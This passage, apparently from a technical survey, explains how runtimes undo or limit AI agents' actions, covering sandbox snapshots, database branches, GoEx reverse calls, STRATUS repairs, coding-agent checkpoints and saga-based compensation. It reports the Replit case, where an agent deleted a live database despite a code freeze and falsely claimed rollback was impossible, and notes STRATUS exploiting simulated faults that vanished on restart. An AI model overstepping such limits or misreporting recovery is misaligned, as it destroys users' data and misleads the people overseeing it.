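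Part of this advantage comes from saving less. E2B and CubeSandbox save an entire virtual machine, while DeltaBox runs all attempts inside one machine and saves only the agent's processes and the task's folder. The attempts share an operating-system kernel, and files outside that folder don't roll back. The fast method also requires a process to have only one thread when it forks. DeltaBox relies on the backup for anything more complex. Frozen processes also use memory, which grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints when Dong and colleagues set no limit.

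*Planarian* (2026) also pairs a file snapshot with a CRIU process checkpoint. CRIU can limit a checkpoint to what has changed since the last one, but after each restore from disk it requires a full checkpoint before it can do this again. Planarian avoids the full checkpoint by altering the creation time recorded for the earlier checkpoint.

For larger programs, *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies a whole running container, including multithreaded programs and the connections between them. The copies share memory until one of them changes it. In a test with a chip-design program, copying the container took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds to save the program's state to disk and load it into a new process. Six copies that had each done some work used 12.2 GB of memory in total, compared with 27.9 GB for six separately loaded instances. The researchers ran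 fixed workloads without a language model, so these figures measure the time and memory that copying takes, not how much it improves an agent's performance.

### Capturing writes without special privileges

Setting up an overlay file system often requires administrator rights, which a developer may not have on a company machine. The Sandlock sandbox (Wang and Zheng, 2026) offers two ways to capture an agent's writes without those rights.

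The default method intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel, for example to open or delete a file. Linux lets an ordinary program supervise another and handle selected system calls for it. When the agent's command opens a file for writing, Sandlock's supervisor redirects the write to a private folder. When the command reads a file or lists a directory, the supervisor combines the private folder with the original.

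The other method uses BranchFS. Sandlock creates a branch when the command starts, and the file system captures the writes itself, so file operations don't each have to go through the supervisor. It can also limit the size of the branch. With either method, Sandlock can commit the changes at the end, discard them or keep them for inspection. A dry-run option previews them.

With its default access rules, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command. The same command took roughly 44 times as long in Docker as in Sandlock. Wang and Zheng don't report how much capturing writes slows a command that changes many files, such as a package installation.

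Sandlock also confines programs by limiting what they can reach. In a sandbox that only confines, any change the agent is allowed to make is final, so if it can write to the project folder, a bad edit to the configuration file stays there. BranchFS makes that edit provisional but doesn't stop the agent from contacting a website. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock's confinement, such as whether a program could read a forbidden folder or connect to an unlisted host, and all ten gave the intended result. None of the checks tested committing or discarding changes.

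Confinement is the useful feature for handling the message to the monitoring site. Sandlock can allow requests by method, host and path, so a runtime could let the agent download the package but block the message. Filtering encrypted requests this way requires the program to trust a certificate from the sandbox. The blocked message has no external effect, but the agent doesn't find out whether the monitoring site would have accepted it.

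### Promoting the copy

The original may change while the agent is working in the copy. BranchFS prevents this by making the parent read-only while branches exist. That is acceptable for a temporary workspace on a server but awkward for a folder a developer is also editing.

If work can continue in both the copy and the original, the runtime has to merge them. It compares each with the version they both started from. If a file changed in only one of them, the runtime keeps the changed file, and if it changed in both, someone has to resolve the conflict. BranchFS can't do this kind of merge yet, and Wang and Zheng list it as future work.

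A merge can succeed and still produce a broken result. Suppose the agent renames a setting in the configuration file, and a colleague meanwhile adds a script that reads the setting under its old name. The changes are in different files, so the merge reports no conflict, but the script fails. Rerunning the tests on the merged version before it replaces the original would catch the failure if a test covers the script.

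Someone also has to decide whether the changes are good enough to commit. In the sample program in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, each process judges its own attempt and commits if it succeeded. This is reasonable if success means passing a test suite that the agent can't edit. If a person decides, the runtime has to keep the commit command away from the agent. This takes some care with BranchFS because it accepts commands through a control file in the workspace. The runtime also has to block further writes during the review so that the agent can't change a file after the reviewer has read it.

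The list of changed files can be a poor basis for this review. A package installation may add thousands of files, making the one-line configuration change hard to find among them. Showing the configuration change line by line and summarising the package by name and version would help. The list also omits the message to the monitoring site, because sending it changed no project files. A reviewer who sees only the file changes might discard the copy and believe that nothing had happened.

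### Database branches

Several database services offer branches that work much like those of a file system. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds customer loyalty tiers to a shop's database. The agent creates a branch and adds a column for the tier. It then creates a second branch from the first and fills in the column, but almost all customers end up in the lowest tier. It goes back to the first branch, where the column is still empty, and starts a third branch from there with better thresholds. When the tests pass, it merges the third branch into the main database and deletes the others.

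An ordinary database transaction could also undo the bad values, but it isn't designed to stay open for hours while an agent compares several versions. Open transactions stop the database from cleaning up old data, and they don't give the agent named, lasting copies to switch between.

Ang and colleagues tested four database services that support branches. Neon marks a point in the database's log of changes, and a new branch shares all data from before that point. Dolt stores data in a tree, and branches share the parts that haven't changed. Xata and Tiger Data copy blocks of storage when a branch changes them. Only Dolt fully supports both comparing and merging branches. Neon supports neither, so the runtime has to promote a result by running the approved changes again on the main database, where the data may have changed since the branch was created.

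Databases handle agents' heavy use of branches poorly. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as humans and rolled back 50 times as often. When Ang and colleagues ran five kinds of agent workload, no system completed all five within two hours. Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and 1,500 times slower at switching between branches, mainly because it starts a new computing instance for each one. The researchers used Neon over the network and ran Dolt on their own machine, which accounts for some of the gap. But Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. In a 1,000-step search in *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), Neon completed 3 per cent of the steps because it limits the number of simultaneous branches. DoltgreSQL, the version of Dolt for PostgreSQL users, completed 17 per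 cent before the two-hour limit.

These are demanding searches, and an agent that needs two or three branches for a database change would be much less affected. A branch still differs from the production database in ways that matter for testing. It contains the data from the moment of branching, but no orders that arrived later. It may also be slower, so a query that takes a minute on the branch could be fast in production. A branch can also contain customers' real email addresses, so a program that runs on it with access to the real mail server can email them.

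### Copies and the trip

For the 1,500-euro trip, the runtime can copy the itinerary file and the draft of the confirmation email. If a travel company runs the agent, the runtime can also give the agent a branch of the company's database. But it can't copy the airline's booking system, so a flight bought from inside a copy is a real purchase, and discarding the copy removes only the saved ticket number.

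Parallel branches make this worse. Suppose the agent explores three combinations of flight and hotel and buys the flight in each branch. The runtime keeps the first branch to finish and discards the other two, but this doesn't cancel their purchases. The travellers have paid 2,700 euros for three flights and need only one.

The airline could offer a test mode, a separate version of its service that accepts the same calls but issues no tickets and charges no cards. The agent could then check that its request is complete and that it can read the reply. Unlike a database branch, a test mode may not contain current data, so its fares can be as misleading as those of a simulated airline. A test booking also reserves no seat, and the runtime can't promote it to a real booking. To get a ticket, the runtime has to call the real service, where the flight may be full.

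It is safer to let each branch search for real prices but not book anything. Each branch writes a proposed itinerary with its total cost, and the runtime promotes one that fits the budget. The runtime then makes the bookings once, outside the copy, so it needs another way to handle them.

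## Undoing calls and limiting the damage they can do

One way to handle a real booking is to let the agent make it, show the user the result, and reverse it if the user objects. Patil and colleagues designed their runtime, GoEx, around this idea. Their argument has four steps:

1. People judge a result more easily than the code or calls that would produce it.
2. The agent should therefore act first, and the user should review what it did.
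3. Some results will be wrong, so the runtime needs a way to undo them.
4. Some actions have no undo, so the runtime has to limit in advance how much harm they can do.

### Are results easier to judge?

The first step is convincing for a script that sorts 400 files into folders, because few users could predict the result from the code, but anyone can check it by opening the folders.

The case for reviewing calls after they run is weaker when an agent books a trip. The agent's proposal to book a certain hotel for 700 euros contains almost everything the hotel's confirmation will. The user can add up two quotes before booking as easily as two receipts afterwards, so reviewing the bookings after they are made provides little new information.

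A result can also look good when the process behind it was bad, which is why Patil and colleagues make an exception for audit reports. On the trip, the agent could similarly get the hotel down to 600 euros by claiming a company discount that the travellers aren't entitled to. The receipts would add up to exactly 1,500 euros, and only the agent's request to the hotel would reveal the problem. Patil and colleagues call their preference for checking results "somewhat philosophical" and expect it to suit most of the cases they consider, which involve many small connected services.

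Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards also depends on timing. Patil and colleagues note that feedback can arrive late, when other work already builds on the mistake. If the agent has already booked an airport transfer to a hotel when the user rejects the hotel, cancelling the room leaves a transfer to the wrong address, and cancelling after the deadline also costs money.

Easy undo may also make people less careful. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which discusses shared systems for reversing agents' actions, warns that users could have less incentive to monitor their agents because the systems' operators would bear the cost of mistakes. Similarly, a traveller with free cancellation has little reason to check the hotel before the agent books it, and the hotel bears the cost of holding the room. Checking and approving requests for reversal also takes human or AI labour.

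### How GoEx finds a reverse call

For web services, GoEx keeps a table that pairs actions with the calls that reverse them. When a user wants to undo an action, GoEx looks for it in the table. If it finds no entry, it prompts a language model to write a reverse call. It then records whether the reversal worked for future use.

Developers decide how closely an action has to match an entry. Sometimes the name of the call is enough, but often the arguments matter too. In an example from Patil and colleagues, sending a Slack message is undone by deleting it, but the delete call may take the number of messages to delete as an argument. If that number is too high, undoing one message would delete others as well.

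Patil and colleagues acknowledge that a reverse call written by a model is not guaranteed to work. They let the model be "wrong at most once" for each new call, because the table then records the failure. But an agent with 200 tools could still make 200 first mistakes, each on real data. A reversal that worked once can also fail with different arguments. For example, an agent might cancel one hotel booking for free, then incur a fee for cancelling another with a stricter rate. GoEx can only record failures that it detects, and it may miss this one if the reply reads "cancelled" without mentioning the fee.

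Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it. The guarantee then depends on how well they know the tools. For example, an entry that pairs booking the hotel with cancelling it would be correct only until the cancellation deadline.

Some entries overstate what a reverse call can do. Patil and colleagues count deleting a sent Slack message as an undo, but someone may already have read it. Deleting an email is easier to reverse. They suggest that the GoEx runtime save a local copy first so it can restore the email even without privileged access to the mail service.

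### Reverse operations and saved versions

GoEx can undo changes to databases and files in two ways. With *reversal*, it makes the change at once, and a model writes an operation to reverse it. With *versioning*, it leaves a database transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change, or, for files, saves earlier versions of the folder with Git, a version-control system.

Reversing a change, restoring a saved value and holding a transaction open have different effects when other people use the same data. Suppose a travel company's database shows 1,500 euros left for a trip. The agent books a hotel and lowers the figure to 800. A colleague then books a 50-euro taxi and lowers it to 750. If the user rejects the hotel, adding back 700 gives 1,450 euros, which is correct. Restoring the saved figure of 1,500 would erase the taxi's cost. If the agent had held a transaction open,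 the colleague would have had to wait for the user's decision before changing the figure.

| Method | Cost | Guarantee | If someone else changes the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse operation from a model | A model call; other users can keep working | None | It can preserve the other change, if it adjusts the current value |
| Open database transaction | Slower, and other users may have to wait | The database restores the earlier state | The other change has to wait |
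| Saved version of a file | Storage space | The runtime restores the files it tracks | A plain restore overwrites the other change |

A reverse operation works best for changes that can run backwards, such as adding a number or renaming a file. Deletions are harder to reverse. GoEx gives the model the original operation and the database's schema, which describes its tables and columns. If the operation deleted all bookings in Lyon, neither the operation nor the schema contains those bookings, so the model can't know what to put back. Restoring the data from a saved copy avoids this problem.

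Git tracks only the folder where it is set up, so GoEx confines the agent's file operations to that folder. Saved versions of a large folder can also take up a lot of space. GoEx's default threshold for considering a switch to an extension for large files is a folder size of 200 MB.

GoEx can test a reverse operation in a container before anyone relies on it. For files, it copies the folder into the container, runs the action and its reverse on the copy, and compares the result with the original. It can compare the full contents or only the file names. Comparing only names is faster but misses edits inside a file that the reverse operation failed to undo.

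Copying a whole database would take a lot of resources, so the model writes a small one for the test. GoEx shows the user the outcome before they commit or undo the change. The same model can write the operation, its reverse and the test data, which is a weakness. In the Lyon example, it could fill the test database with two invented bookings and write a reverse operation that inserts the same two. The test would pass, but undoing the real deletion would insert the invented bookings instead of restoring the real ones.

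Patil and colleagues describe GoEx's design but report no experiments on it, so they don't report how often a model gets a reverse call right, with or without the container test.

### Limiting damage where undo is missing

When GoEx can't undo an action, it relies on damage confinement, Patil and colleagues' term for limiting the worst that can happen. How strict the limit should be depends on the user. In their example, someone may accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to access their bank account.

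The main way to limit damage is to restrict the agent's permissions. An agent that can read emails but not send them can't send a confidential one to the wrong person. GoEx stores passwords and access tokens on the user's device and releases only those the task appears to require. It also runs the generated code in a container.

GoEx currently chooses which credentials to release by checking whether the user's request contains the name of a service. For example, "I would like to send a slack message" releases access to Slack but not to the bank. This test is crude because it would also release access to Slack for "Email the team, but don't post this on Slack", and it would find no match in "tell the team that the flight is late". It also doesn't check whether the agent's action within a service is safe. If the user asks for a confirmation email, GoEx releases the email credentials, and the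 agent can still write to the wrong address. Developers can replace the word match with a stricter rule.

A payment card with a limit of 1,500 euros would suit the trip better, because the bank would decline any booking that took the total over the limit, whatever the agent intended. The card caps the loss at 1,500 euros, but whether the travellers lose money still depends on the order of the payments. If the hotel payment goes through first, the bank declines the flight, and the agent can cancel the hotel for free. If the flight goes through first, the travellers have a 900-euro ticket and nowhere to stay.

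### A no-regression rule for cloud repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use undo to let agents repair cloud services without human approval. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts repairs, and an undo agent reverses attempts that make things worse. Each attempt follows the same steps:

1. The system records the current state.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
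3. The system measures how severe the failure is now. If the service hasn't crashed and the severity hasn't risen, the repair stays.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state, and the repair agent can try a different plan.

The severity of a state *s* is a weighted sum:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*,

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments, such as a promised response time, and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. A complete crash has infinite severity.

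In one example, an upgrade temporarily raises the severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the upgrade is kept. In another, a faulty version of a program raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, so the undo agent returns the system to 15. Since every attempt ends at the same severity or lower, repeated attempts cannot leave the system worse than it started. Chen and colleagues call this property transactional no-regression.

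The guarantee applies only between attempts. Chen and colleagues call the values during an attempt hidden because the other agents don't see them. But customers of a live service would notice the rise to 30, and undo can't repair a request that has already failed. The rule also covers only what the formula measures. If a repair lost customer records without triggering an alert, the severity would stay the same and the repair would count as a success.

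The proof also assumes that undo is exact. To get close to this, STRATUS allows only actions it can undo. It rejects destructive actions or replaces them with recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

STRATUS keeps the agent's actions in a stack, along with the earlier state of whatever each action changed. If the agent changes a program's settings twice and then deletes a running copy of it, the undo agent restores the copy first, then reverses the second change and finally the first. Kubernetes makes this easier because it continually adjusts the system to match a stored description, and the undo agent can write back the old description. The undo agent works through the stack mechanically, without the model that GoEx needs to invent reverse operations.

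A lock lets only one agent make changes at a time, which prevents conflicts like the one over the taxi. The lock covers STRATUS's own agents and presumably wouldn't stop an engineer from changing the same settings by hand. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems.

They tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures. The best of the other agents solved six. Removing parts of STRATUS showed how much undo contributed:

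| Version | Problems solved, of 13 | Average time (seconds) | Average cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 | 0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 1,222 | 0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 812 | 0.88 |

Retries helped little when each one started with the damage left by the last. With undo, each retry started from the original failure, and the agent needed less time than when retrying without undo. This is good evidence that undo can make an agent more capable as well as safer, although the benchmark is small and GPT-4o is an old model.

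On another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems (50 per cent), while the benchmark's own agent solved 9.2 per cent. This result is harder to interpret because, in eight ITBench problems, STRATUS exploited the fact that the simulated faults disappeared when it restarted the failing programs. A wrong setting or broken hardware would usually survive a restart. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that evidence for reversible agent actions and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

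### Checkpoints in coding agents

Many coding agents save checkpoints of a project so that users can go back to an earlier one. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence of how well such features work in 26 coding agents and 12 runtimes for long-lived agents. Of these 38 systems, 34 documented some form of rollback or undo. Hapuarachchi found reports of real use for 15 of them, and only one report described a full recovery.

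Undo can reverse too much or too little. A user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work along with it. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. To avoid both problems, a runtime would have to record whether the user, the main agent or a sub-agent made each change. It could then reverse only the agents' changes and ask the user about files the user had also edited.

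The reports don't give a failure rate. Of the 128 reports across all the recovery features in the study, 98 relied only on GitHub issues, which people usually open when something has gone wrong. Language models also did the initial classification, and Hapuarachchi then checked it against the sources.

Resuming an interrupted session from a checkpoint worked equally poorly, with one full recovery in 27 reports. Some users first had to delete old lock files by hand, and some sessions came back without their settings. Logs of the agent's actions worked better, with full recovery in seven of 25 reports and no outright failures, because users could see what had happened and repair it themselves. This is a good reason to store the log where a rollback won't erase it.

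None of the 38 systems offered a general way to offset actions that the agent had completed in outside systems.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security study of checkpoints in agent systems, found five recurring kinds of failure and concluded that restoring a checkpoint correctly doesn't guarantee a secure recovery. Suppose a user revokes an agent's access to the company card and later rolls back to a checkpoint made before the change. If the checkpoint includes the agent's permissions, the agent gets its access back.

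### Rollback in research on persistent agents

Rollback appears less often in research on agents that keep memories, permissions and other state between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works and found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, while only 27 offered any kind of rollback. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it took.

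The count is only a rough guide. The 435 works include surveys, benchmarks and older research on human memory, which one wouldn't expect to offer rollback. The 27 also cover three different abilities: restoring an agent's stored information, reversing a partly finished workflow, and undoing effects in the outside world. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so they probably didn't miss a large body of it.

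They argue that an agent can't undo the consequences of bad information unless it records which information led to each action. Suppose an agent wrongly remembers that an airline refunds its cheapest fares, and it buys flights for three different trips on that basis. Correcting the memory prevents more of these purchases, but to find the three already made, the runtime needs a link from each one to that memory.

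### The deleted Replit database

A case from July 2025 shows why undoing calls and limiting their damage both matter. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported from his posts that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems.

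The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. According to a post reproduced by LatestLY, it claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database. But Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work, and Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim from the agent in future.

A model may have no information about which backups exist and still give a confident answer. The runtime or the database service should therefore show the user directly which versions it can restore. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

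Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on a new feature could no longer reach the live data. It also worked on better rollback and a planning mode for discussing changes with the agent without risking code. NDTV reported that Masad also mentioned one-click restoration from backups and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

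Unlike the freeze, separate databases limit the damage even if the agent ignores an instruction. Rollback is still necessary for mistakes within the development environment, but it can undo more than the mistake. According to a description quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, Replit's rollback covers the entire development environment, including the user's own edits, database changes and the conversation with the agent. A user who goes back an hour to recover a deleted table may also lose an hour of their own work.

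## Compensating completed steps when a workflow fails

A runtime can send an airline a request to cancel a booking, but it can't restore the airline's database to an earlier version. When a task fails after several bookings, the runtime has to determine which ones to offset, with which calls and in what order. Most systems that do this use a saga, a workflow of separately completed steps, each with its own compensating action.

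Database researchers first proposed sagas to shorten waiting times. A long transaction holds parts of a database and delays shorter transactions that need them. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) suggested writing the long transaction as a sequence of smaller ones, so that other transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

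### How a saga runs

A saga has steps T₁ to Tₙ, which each complete on their own, and compensations C₁ to Cₙ. If every step succeeds, no compensation runs. If T₃ fails, the run is

T₁, T₂, T₃ (fails), C₂, C₁.

C₃ doesn't run, because a failed database transaction leaves no changes behind. A failed call to another company's tool offers no such assurance.

A saga shortens waits but gives up two properties of an ordinary transaction. Other people can see and act on the result of T₁ before the saga finishes. The saga's compensations also only offset the earlier steps and don't erase them.

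### The trip as a saga

Neither booking fails in the 1,500-euro trip, so the saga needs a step that can fail, which is the check of the total against the budget. Suppose the agent does this check last:

| Step | Effect | Compensation | Euros recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁: buy the flight | 900 euros spent | C₁: cancel the ticket | 0 |
| T₂: book the hotel | 700 euros spent | C₂: cancel the room | 700 |
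| T₃: email the travellers | They have a confirmation | C₃: send a correction | – |
| T₄: check the total | 1,600 exceeds 1,500, so the saga fails | None | – |

The runtime now runs C₃, C₂ and C₁. Even though the saga has worked as designed, the 900 euros for the flight are lost, and the travellers have two emails. Anyone who reads only the first will expect to fly.

C₁ makes matters worse, because cancelling the ticket recovers nothing and removes the option of keeping the flight and finding a room for 600 euros. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, discusses a similar case, in which a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. Microsoft recommends offering a different hotel and letting the customer decide whether to cancel the flights.

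The guide also advises placing irreversible steps after all critical checks. For the trip, the agent would book the hotel first, since it can cancel the hotel for free if the fare exceeds the remaining budget or the flight sells out.

### What durable workflow engines provide

The program that runs a saga can crash. If it crashes just after booking the hotel, it needs a record of the booking when it restarts. Temporal's *Saga design pattern explained* therefore describes compensations as half of a saga and saved progress as the other half. Temporal makes a durable workflow engine, which records the result of each step so that a restarted program can continue from there. The engine also retries failed steps and resumes compensating after a crash.

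Developers still have to write the compensations. In an example from Temporal's *Saga Pattern*, a program creates a customer account, adds an address, adds a client record and links a bank account. If the last step fails, the program disconnects the bank account, removes the client record and clears the address. It leaves the empty account in place because the developer judged that acceptable.

The program disconnects the bank account even though the linking step failed, because a call can take effect even if its reply never arrives. Temporal recommends registering each compensation before its step starts, and writing it so that it does nothing if the step never took effect. Cloudflare's engine also compensates the failed step, according to Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau in *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*. *Compensation (Saga)* describes a simpler rule for Airbnb's Skipper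 engine, which compensates only the steps that succeeded. That rule would miss a step that took effect but was reported as failed. Compensating failed steps as well requires the compensation to find out whether the step took effect, which is itself a hard problem.

### Compensations that fail, come late or cost money

A compensation is an ordinary call, so it can fail too. Microsoft advises developers to record a rollback's progress, make every compensation safe to repeat, and alert a person when retries don't help.

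Workflow engines differ in how they handle the remaining compensations when one keeps failing. Temporal recommends logging the failure and continuing, but its Python example would stop because the loop doesn't catch the error. Cloudflare's engine normally stops.

When a compensation fails, either stopping or continuing with the rest can be wrong. Kavitha and colleagues use the example of a transfer from bank A to bank B. Suppose 100 euros have reached B when a later step fails. The rollback should take the money back from B and then return it to A. If the recipient has already withdrawn it and B refuses, the program should stop, because refunding A anyway would leave the company running the transfer 100 euros short. But if an agent has booked a hotel and a rental car, it should still cancel the car when the hotel cancellation fails.

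A compensation can also succeed too late. Suppose free cancellation of a hotel room ends at midnight and the hotel's system is down until 1 a.m. A runtime that keeps retrying will eventually cancel the room, but the hotel may keep some of the money. Waiting for a person to approve the cancellation can have the same result. The runtime should therefore store the deadline with the compensation and warn someone before it passes.

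Compensations have effects of their own. *Enterprise Integration Patterns*, a reference site on connecting software systems, notes that airlines typically charge cancellation fees, which help pay for holding seats that customers may give back. The agent has to count such a fee against the budget when it plans again. It may also be unable to rebook a room it has just cancelled if another guest has taken it. A correction email can arrive after the travellers have acted on the original.

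### Why order follows dependencies

Sagas compensate in reverse order because later steps may build on earlier ones. Suppose the agent books a room and then adds breakfast to the booking. If it cancels the room first, cancelling the breakfast may fail because the booking no longer exists. Enterprise Integration Patterns therefore requires reverse order for successive operations on the same resource.

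When steps don't depend on each other, an agent has more freedom to choose the order in which it compensates them. Microsoft points out that a program can compensate some steps in parallel, and that it should start with the most sensitive ones if delaying them would do harm. For example, if an agent has to cancel a hotel by midnight and a train ticket that stays refundable for a week, it should cancel the hotel first, even if it booked the train last.

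Steps that run in parallel can finish in a different order from one run to the next. Cloudflare's engine therefore compensates steps in the reverse of their recorded start order.

### When a model chooses the steps

Durable engines are useful for agents even without compensation. Temporal (2025) gives the example of an agent that books flights to Whistler in Canada and crashes before it finds a hotel. If the agent restarts from the beginning, the model might choose Japan and book a second set of flights. An engine that has recorded the model's earlier replies lets the agent go on to look for a hotel in Whistler.

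This protects the agent against crashes, but it doesn't cancel anything. The sample agents in Temporal's post and in Temporal's *AI Agent Reference Architecture* register no compensations. The reference architecture relies on approval for risky actions such as sending an email or deleting records, and its example waits up to 24 hours for a reviewer.

Compensations are harder to add to an agent than to a fixed program. The developer of a fixed program can write the cancellation next to the booking, but in an agent the same line of code runs whichever tool the model picks, so the runtime has to look up the matching compensation during the task. Dependencies between steps are also harder to find, because the reason for choosing certain hotel dates may exist only in the model's reasoning.

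It is also less clear when an agent has failed. Cloudflare's engine starts a rollback only when the whole workflow fails, not when the program catches an error and carries on. Many agents catch errors and pass them to the model so that it can try something else. If the model eventually replies that it couldn't arrange the trip, the engine may record the workflow as having ended normally, and the hotel stays booked. The developer has to give the agent an explicit way to abandon a task and make that trigger the rollback.

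### SagaLLM

In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) apply sagas to groups of language-model agents. They argue that models lose track of earlier constraints in long conversations and are poor at checking their own work, so SagaLLM assigns constraint tracking and checking to separate agents.

SagaLLM has a model draft several itineraries, which the user revises until one is satisfactory. It then turns the chosen plan into a saga. In Chang and Geng's example, a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne for at most $5,000 becomes five bookings: a flight, a hotel, a train, a second hotel and a return flight. The compensation for each booking is to cancel it on the provider's terms.

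When SagaLLM plans a trip, a context agent stores details the planning model might lose, including booking references, cancellation deadlines, the running total and the dependencies between bookings. Validation agents with short prompts check the outputs, for instance by confirming that the total is still under $5,000. If a booking fails, SagaLLM uses the dependencies to decide which other bookings to cancel, and replans only the affected part of the trip.

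Chang and Geng tested the approach on four problems from REALM-Bench, a collection of planning tasks. In one, a family must coordinate airport pick-ups and cooking before Thanksgiving dinner, and the father's flight is then delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's revised schedule broke four stated constraints. For example, it left the turkey unattended in the oven and moved dinner from 6:00 to 6:30.

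In another, Pat collects two wedding guests at the airport and drives off at 12:50. At 1:00, an accident triples all travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 produced a schedule in which Pat left for the airport at 1:05, although he had already been there. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions to prevent this, and recalculates only the rest of the journey:

T_new = T_elapsed + *M* × (T_total − T_elapsed),

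where *M* is the factor by which travel slows down. If Pat is ten minutes into a 40-minute drive to the wedding, the new total is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes. He arrives at 2:30, in time for the photographs at 3:00.

These tests show that the models of early 2025 often replanned badly, but they are weak evidence that SagaLLM's compensations work. The agents drew up schedules and didn't make or cancel any bookings. The March 2025 version of the paper compares SagaLLM with ordinary models using words such as "always" and "guaranteed" and gives no success rates. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, yet they call the schedule from OpenAI's o1 model feasible, if imprecise.

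### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, leave the planning to the agent and add recovery underneath it. A developer attaches RAC to an agent framework, usually without changing the agent's code. RAC then handles each tool call as follows:

1. An interceptor logs the call and its inputs, runs the tool and logs the result.
2. If the call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again.
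3. If that doesn't help, RAC asks a model for an alternative call.
4. If the alternative fails too, RAC goes through the completed calls in the log in reverse order. For each one it looks up a compensation, fills in the inputs, such as a booking reference, and runs it.
5. RAC adds a report to the agent's context, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

Perera and colleagues criticise SagaLLM for leaving critical choices to prompts. In SagaLLM, a model writes the code that carries out the plan and chooses the compensation for each tool and its inputs. A mistake in any of these can leave unwanted effects. In RAC, ordinary code controls the rollback. However, RAC shared two of the three weaknesses in most of their tests, because a model still chose the compensations and their inputs.

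The most relevant tests involve failures that the task description doesn't mention. Two are scheduling problems with machines that break down, either temporarily or for good. In the third, the agent books flights for three people, the last booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the first two. The table shows successes in three runs, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4:

| System | Temporary breakdown | Permanent breakdown | Third booking fails |
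|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0, then 0 | 0, then 3 | 0, then 0 |
| Agent with recovery instructions | 3, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 0, then 0 |
| SagaLLM | 1, then 1 | 2, then 0 | 1, then 0 |
| RAC | 3, then 3 | 3, then 3 | 2, then 0 |

RAC did best with the weaker model. With GPT-5.4, an agent given only recovery instructions did equally well. No system succeeded with GPT-5.4 on the flight bookings, the problem that most needs compensation. Perera and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucinations, but with three runs per cell it could also be chance.

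RAC's clearest advantage is efficiency. On five REALM-Bench problems where the task description mentioned the failures, RAC used between 9,000 and 33,000 tokens per problem, and SagaLLM used between 52,000 and 250,000. SagaLLM's validator sometimes rejected the plan and triggered a new one, which led to 137 compensations on the basic Thanksgiving problem. With the limits removed for the permanent breakdown, SagaLLM replanned ten times, used five million tokens and ran about 34,000 needless compensations before it stopped. RAC also ran some needless compensations. The paper reports 15 on the flight bookings, where a correct run needs two.

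SagaLLM and RAC had similar success rates on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, between 97 and 100 per cent. But an agent can succeed on these tasks by handing the customer over to a person. In the telecom tasks, SagaLLM completed 2 per cent of the work itself, compared with 99 per cent for RAC.

SagaLLM's test results may not reflect its original design, because its published code failed to run and Perera and colleagues repaired it themselves after its authors didn't reply. The tests also hardly cover some of the design's strengths. On the 1,500-euro trip, SagaLLM's budget check would reject a 1,600-euro plan before the agent bought anything. RAC responds to errors, and neither booking produces one, so the developer would have to write an extra prompt to detect the overspend. RAC would then cancel everything, including the flight, because it has no partial rollback, whereas SagaLLM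 can replan just the hotel. Perera and colleagues accept that planning first is more efficient when the plan is right, and they suggest combining the two approaches.

Trofimov and Novikov rate RAC as only a partial safeguard against residue. RAC doesn't hold back irreversible calls or protect against duplicates when it retries.

### Who supplies the compensation

RAC looks for a compensation in the developer's settings first, then in the tool provider's description, and finally asks a model.

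Developers know the purpose of the task, so they can decide, for example, that an empty account can be left in place. But they have to write an entry for every tool and update it when the provider changes something.

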